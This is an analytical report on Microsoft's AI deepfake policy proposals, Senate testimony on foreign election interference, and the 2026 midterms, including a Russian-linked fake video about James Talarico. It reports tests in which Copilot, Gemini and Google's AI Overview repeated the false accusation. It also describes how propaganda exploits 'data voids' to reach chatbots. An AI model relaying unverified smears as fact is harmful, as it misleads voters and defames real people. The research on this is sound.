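Smith's second priority would have applied to Microsoft itself. It would have required companies whose AI produces sophisticated audio and images to attach provenance metadata, the signed record of where a file came from. Microsoft wanted the law to call for "state-of-the-art" tools and refer to industry standards without requiring C2PA, the standard it had co-founded. Companies would have to comply only as far as was technically feasible.

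This would keep the law from tying companies to the methods of 2024 while researchers were still looking for better ones. It would also make it hard to say when a company had broken the law. C2PA would probably benefit in any case, since Microsoft cited it as an example of a relevant standard.

Microsoft also wanted to ban people from removing or altering provenance metadata, and compared this to the ban on removing a car's identification number. People could still delete personal details from a record, and researchers could still test the systems. Microsoft warned that labels would be useless if platforms stripped them out, but its ban would cover only "intentionally deceptive" removal. A site that deletes metadata from every upload to save space could continue, because it is not trying to deceive anyone.

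In Congress, the ban was section 511 of the Senate's intelligence authorisation bill for 2025, sponsored by Mark Warner. Microsoft called the section "a common-sense effort" in its paper, and Smith recommended it to Warner's committee in September. Congress passed an intelligence authorisation that December as part of the annual defence act, apparently without the ban. The next month President Donald Trump revoked the executive order that provided for guidance to federal agencies on labelling their own content. Microsoft had applauded that plan and wanted to speed it up.

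No general federal labelling law followed. Two bills on Steptoe's list would require disclosure of AI-generated material, one by federal officials in their publications and the other in election communications. Neither had got beyond introduction by August 2026.

California went further with its AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026 after a delay and requires the largest AI companies to embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems generate. From 2027, an amendment will also forbid large platforms from knowingly removing provenance data where it is technically feasible to keep it. This ban applies even if the platform doesn't intend to deceive anyone, so it closes much of the gap in Microsoft's proposal. The European Union's AI Act likewise requires AI companies to mark synthetic content in a form machines can detect.

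### Sexual images and child abuse

Smith's third priority has had the most success in Congress. Microsoft had recommended that NCII laws cover anyone who knowingly makes or shares such images, even without proof that the person meant to cause distress. It endorsed two federal bills: the SHIELD Act, on sharing real intimate images, and the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, which would also have let victims sue.

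Congress passed a different bill, the Take It Down Act, and Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. It makes publishing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent a federal crime, and platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. For images of adults, prosecutors must show either that the offender intended harm or that the publication caused it, which gives victims much of what Microsoft had asked for.

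Groups that wanted to help victims criticized the removal duty. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, whose helpline Microsoft had said deserved more federal money, welcomed the new criminal offense but warned that people could easily misuse the takedown process. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, feared that platforms would delete lawful material to avoid trouble. The act gave victims no right to sue. The DEFIANCE Act would create one for sexual deepfakes. Steptoe recorded that the Senate passed it in January 2026 and that the House had still not acted by August.

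Microsoft mainly wanted the states to make clear that their CSAM bans include synthetic images. It also asked that AI developers be allowed to train detection tools on abuse images they lawfully hold, and that they have legal protection when they test whether their own models can produce such material. Without that protection, a company could break the law by generating illegal images while testing its safeguards.

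### Election deepfakes and the courts

Microsoft endorsed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act in November 2023. The bill would probably have covered the Biden robocall, because it applies to anyone who distributes a deceptive fake of a federal candidate to influence an election. Smith told the Senate that candidates needed "meaningful recourse" against such fakes. The bill's sponsors reintroduced it in the next Congress, but three months before the 2026 midterms, Steptoe still listed its status as introduced.

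Microsoft supported a petition asking the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to apply its rule on fraudulent misrepresentation to AI-generated campaign advertisements. In September 2024 the commission declined to write a new rule, but issued an interpretation confirming that the existing one applies whatever technology a campaign uses. Smith said Microsoft was "encouraged and supportive." The part of the rule that deals with misrepresenting an opponent covers candidates and their agents, so a foreign government or an independent prankster would usually fall outside it.

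Many states passed election deepfake laws, as Smith had encouraged them to, and some were challenged in court. In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down two California laws in a case brought by Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a fake Kamala Harris voice-over. Mendez found that the first, a ban on deceptive election content, violated the First Amendment. The second, which required large platforms to block such content, conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, he found.

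Section 230 would not stop Congress, which can make exceptions to its own laws, but the First Amendment would still apply. The federal bill is somewhat safer than California's ban because it exempts parody outright, whereas California required parodists to label their work. Still, it would punish speech about candidates, which courts protect more strongly than almost any other kind. Smith said the bill had "important exceptions," but they may not be wide enough.

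State laws also face pressure from the federal government. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The NO FAKES Act would override many state laws on digital copies of people, except those in place by 2 January 2025.

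In the white paper, Microsoft wanted states to be free to pass their own laws against synthetic fraud, which would apply mainly to criminals. But it preferred "a single federal standard" for requiring companies like Microsoft to tell people when they are talking to an AI system.

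## Foreign influence operations, from Smith's 2024 testimony to the 2026 midterms

On 18 September 2024, 48 days before the US presidential election, Smith testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee about foreign interference. Kent Walker of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Nick Clegg of Meta appeared beside him. X declined to send anyone, according to Hendrix's transcript of the hearing, *US Senate Intelligence Committee Hearing on Election Protection* (2024). Smith began his written testimony with what Iran, Russia and China were doing, little of which involved AI, and ended it with requests for new laws.

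### Smith's account of Iran, Russia and China

Smith told the senators that technology companies should follow two principles: preserve free expression, and defend American voters against foreign states that try to deceive them. He said the companies' three roles were to stop foreign states from exploiting American products and platforms, protect candidates and election officials, and prepare the public for deception. He called the last role "quite possibly the most important," presumably because he expected some deception to get past the companies.

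Smith said the presidential race had also become "an election of Iran versus Trump and Russia versus Harris." He was more careful in his written testimony, where he said that Iran had targeted both parties but was inclined to attack Donald Trump's campaign, while Russia was inclined to attack Kamala Harris's. He wrote that China wanted to collect intelligence and stir up discord, and had shown no clear preference for either candidate.

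Much of the evidence on Iran concerned hacking. In June an Iranian group broke into a political operative's personal account and used it to send a phishing email to someone on a presidential campaign. Microsoft's software blocked the email. Another Iranian group got into a county government account in a swing state, but Smith wrote that Microsoft did not know whether this was related to the election. The Chinese accounts posed as American voters, asked their followers about divisive issues and posted short clips from mainstream news. Some clips attacking the Biden administration got hundreds of thousands of views.

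Russia's most-viewed videos came from a group that Microsoft calls Storm-1516, which filmed staged scenes. In May it released a video of supposed Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump. Some foreign news outlets reported it as genuinely Ukrainian, and it received several million impressions. A video from late August, in which supposed Harris supporters attacked a supposed Trump supporter, received at least five million impressions. A third, about a hit-and-run falsely attributed to Harris, reportedly drew more than two million views in a week. These figures count impressions and views rather than individual people, so they do not show how many people watched or how many of them could vote in the United States.

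Other Russian operatives copied news brands. Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, displayed fake Fox News and *Washington Post* pages that carried real journalists' bylines and could be identified as fake only by their web addresses. Smith said companies should remove such pages whatever their politics, because they are counterfeits that misuse a trademark. NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, reported in *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* (September 2026) that Russia's use of the tactic had increased 850% in a year.

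Smith gave fewer examples that involved AI. He said that a Russian group had posted an "AI enhanced video" that morning that made Harris appear to say things at a rally that she never said. In his written testimony, he mentioned two other deceptively edited videos of Harris but did not say whether the editing had involved AI. He conceded that AI had so far been "less impactful than many had feared," and that Microsoft had not yet seen it used to any real effect in the US election. Walker and Clegg gave similar accounts of what their companies had seen.

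Smith had feared it too, both in 2023 and when he launched the Munich accord in February. In September he still warned that nobody knew what attackers had planned for the remaining 48 days, and that determined states would keep improving their use of AI.

Still, the staged videos show a gap in the remedies Smith had been promoting. A provenance record could accurately show that a camera had filmed the scene, a watermark decoder would find nothing, and the Munich accord did not cover ordinary video. The videos also suggest one reason AI had mattered so little, which is that a group has little need for deepfakes if it can get five million impressions by filming a fake assault.

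### The 48 hours before and after a vote

Smith predicted that "the most perilous moment" would come 48 hours before the election. He based this mainly on a fake recording in which Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote, which had appeared two days before Slovakia's election.

According to Smith, a Russian group released the recording on Telegram, through the private account of a senior Slovak official's spouse. On the same day, one of Russia's most senior officials accused the United States of plotting to buy votes and steal the election. Smith saw three parts to the operation: a believable fake, a way to release it and a prominent person to amplify the story.

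He gave them no direct evidence that Russia had made the recording. The official's accusation fits a planned operation, but it would also fit a government that took advantage of somebody else's fake. Microsoft had also accepted that nobody could show the recording decided the result. To account for the five-point margin, the recording would have had to move roughly one vote in 40 directly from Šimečka's party to the winner. That is possible, but the party's loss after the deepfake appeared is not evidence that the deepfake caused it.

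The argument about timing does not depend on who won. A fake that appears two days before a vote leaves journalists and the victim little time to answer it, and the false Biden robocall in New Hampshire also came two days before polling. But Americans vote over several weeks. Smith noted that some people in Pennsylvania had already cast their ballots, so the 48 hours before their own vote had already passed.

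Warner agreed about the danger before election day but thought the 48 hours after the polls closed could be "equally if not more significant," especially if the result was close. False evidence of fraud could then persuade people to reject the count. He asked each company how it would increase its staffing. Smith had already promised in his written testimony to set up a situation room to handle urgent problems and stay in contact with similar rooms at other companies.

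### When a foreign state repeats an American opinion

Marco Rubio, the committee's senior Republican, wanted companies to take down the fake Fox News pages, but he worried about how they would treat Americans' real opinions. Some Americans opposed US involvement in Ukraine, and Vladimir Putin hoped that others would join them. If Russian accounts spread an American's post on the subject, Rubio said, a company that treated the post as part of an influence operation would stigmatize the person who wrote it.

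His example was from 2020, when 51 former intelligence officials signed a letter saying that a story about Hunter Biden's laptop had the marks of Russian disinformation. The story was not Russian disinformation, but Twitter locked the *New York Post*'s account and Facebook temporarily showed the story to fewer people. Clegg told the committee that Meta no longer demoted stories in this way.

Senator Angus King suggested that companies act only against foreign activity, and Smith agreed that they should start there. When King asked whether companies could tell where something came from, Smith answered "not always, but often, yes." Walker was less confident that Google could identify covert foreign content on its services, and accepted that the company could not know how much it was missing.

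Senator Susan Collins wanted a label to show readers when a post came from Russia. Smith called it an interesting idea but preferred to begin with Americans signing their own material. He said the Republican National Convention had put Content Credentials on more than 4,000 images, which is some evidence that political organizations were willing to use Microsoft's tool. Clegg pointed out that Russian networks would not honestly label their own fakes.

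Senator Jon Ossoff then asked about a fake that a company could prove was false but could not trace to a foreign state. Clegg said Meta would label it and could limit its circulation. Smith said Microsoft did not have the same kind of consumer platform, but he also favored labels and a quick public warning. This approach partly answers Rubio, since a company can label a video as fake without accusing the people who shared it of working for Russia. Labels wouldn't help with a genuine opinion that foreign accounts have made more visible.

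### How well AI detects deepfakes

A company must detect a fake before it can label it. Smith was optimistic about detection at the hearing, telling Senator Martin Heinrich that "AI is especially good at detecting the use of AI to create content." But Microsoft had acknowledged in its white paper seven weeks earlier that experts doubted detection would keep working.

Microsoft's AI for Good Lab had built models to assess whether AI had generated or altered an image or video, training them on about 200,000 examples of real and AI-made content. Such detectors generally learn patterns that tend to distinguish the two, then use them to estimate whether a new file is real or AI-made. Newer image generators may not leave the same patterns, so the lab kept making samples with the latest tools. Smith gave the size of the training set but no error rates, so it is hard to judge how well the models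 worked.

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose one video in 100 is fake and a detector correctly classifies 95% of real videos and 95% of fakes. Among 10,000 videos, it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag 495 real videos, so about five in six alarms would be false. Smith seemed aware of the problem, because he told Ossoff that companies should have confidence "approaching certainty" before they act. He also wanted human judgment, including crowdsourcing, to support the software.

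That is sensible, but it takes time, and Smith had just warned about an attack that would leave only two days to respond. It also offers no protection against Storm-1516's staged scenes, because even a perfect AI detector would classify them as real video.

### How much AI mattered in 2024

Five weeks after the hearing, Microsoft published an update by Clint Watts, who ran MTAC, titled *As the U.S. election nears, Russia, Iran and China step up influence efforts*. The increase was consistent with what Smith had told the Senate to expect from Iran, but it did not make 2024 the AI election that many people had predicted.

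In *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, Frazier (2025) concluded that most 2024 elections went smoothly and that attackers had little or no success in using AI to influence the US election. He relied heavily on reports from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had looked for misuse with Clio, a tool that sorts users' conversations with its Claude chatbot into general topics. It found that fewer than 1% of conversations involved elections, and that only a small proportion of the people seeking election information tried to break the rules.

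These reports are useful because outsiders cannot see what people ask a private chatbot to do, but each company can count only the abuse it notices on its own products. A Russian group running an open model on its own computers would not appear in the figures. Counts of conversations also do not measure what voters saw or believed. Frazier himself noted the many deepfakes online, including Russian videos aimed at the US election, and he did not think the companies' safeguards were enough.

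*AI and Elections*, an analysis by the R Street Institute, a think tank, likewise judged that AI's effects in 2024 were "far less than originally feared," but warned that better tools could make 2026 worse. Frazier credited the safeguards for part of the good result and wanted governments to make some of them compulsory. It is hard to tell how much the safeguards helped, because deepfakes may simply not have persuaded many people, or propagandists may have been content with older methods.

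Senator Tom Cotton argued at the hearing for keeping foreign influence operations in proportion. He cited the committee's finding that in 2016 Twitter's users produced more election content in about three hours than all of Russia's agents combined. His comparison is a good reason not to assume that a foreign post changed an election, though a single fake that millions of people see can matter more than its share of election content suggests.

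### The fake video of James Talarico

By the 2026 midterms, AI was a routine part of American campaigning. The Wesleyan Media Project counted $137 million of spending on 220 AI-generated political advertisements up to 11 October, according to Raw Story's *Alarms blare as Republicans unleash tsunami of deepfaked attack ads* (2026). AI-generated advertisements are not necessarily deceptive, but a policy aimed only at foreign states would not cover this spending.

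On 20 October, senior Democrats in Congress urged social media companies and AI developers to strengthen their protections against foreign influence and deceptive AI content (DiMolfetta, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*, 2026). In a video that appeared the same day, a man who claimed to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, accused Talarico of sexual abuse. The real former student told Lead Stories that he was not the man in the video (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026).

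More than 850,000 people viewed it in the first day, before X suspended the account. The network analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516, which in 2024 had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, Harris's running mate. Darren Linvill of Clemson University reached the same conclusion, partly because accounts that shared the new material had also shared the group's earlier videos. These links make Russian involvement likely but do not prove it. The Russian embassy did not immediately respond, and it has denied interfering in past US elections.

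*Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by MPR News, described a second video, which attacked Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. It imitated a newscast and used the name and picture of a former intern, who said the claims attributed to her were "completely made up." Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes, thought AI had probably generated the Talarico video, but called the one about Brown a "fairly low-tech fake." Copies of the videos were still online a week after the Talarico video appeared, some with hundreds of shares.

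Storm-1516 had apparently moved from staged scenes to an AI-generated witness, much as Smith had warned. The video came out two weeks before election day rather than in the final 48 hours, but only one day after early voting began in Texas.

### How Copilot and Google repeated the accusation

The following morning, NewsGuard asked several AI products whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overview, the summary above search results, all repeated the false claim. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argued that AI had become a way to distribute propaganda as well as to make it.

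Brandt attributed the failure to a "data void," a subject on which little reliable information exists. A chatbot that searches the web for a new accusation may find posts repeating it before journalists have had time to check it. The chatbot then answers in its own words, so the claim no longer looks like a post from an unknown account. Brandt thought Storm-1516 might have benefited without trying to influence the chatbots. She wanted chatbots to warn users when information was scarce or poorly sourced, as many search engines do.

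Two other tests help show when this happens. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, August 2026) describes an experiment by NPR and NewsGuard using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but AI summaries above search results did worse. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) reports much worse results from asking Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral in 71%.

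The results are compatible because the second test targeted the conditions in which chatbots are weakest. It also counted contested claims along with false ones and did not include Copilot. The index suggested blocking sites that researchers have tied to hostile states. That could help with an established propaganda site, but Storm-1516 released the Talarico video through an account on X.

Probably few voters encountered the accusation through a chatbot. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cited a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. The survey may miss people who read AI summaries in ordinary search engines. Bode and Groome also cited research by Kevin Greene of Princeton, who found that most answers about voter eligibility and when, where and how to vote were about 92% to 95% accurate.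 Accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

Companies can improve those answers by connecting chatbots to official records. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT gets registration deadlines and polling places from a group that works with election officials. But Copilot could not have used a similar database to find out that an accusation made the day before was false.

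In a post on 15 September 2026 announcing its safeguards for the midterms, Microsoft wrote that election information "changes quickly and can be incomplete, contested, or stripped of essential context." Five weeks later Copilot repeated a probable Russian smear, the sort of exploitation of American products that Smith had told the Senate companies must prevent. Neither Microsoft nor Google replied when NewsGuard asked for comment, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.
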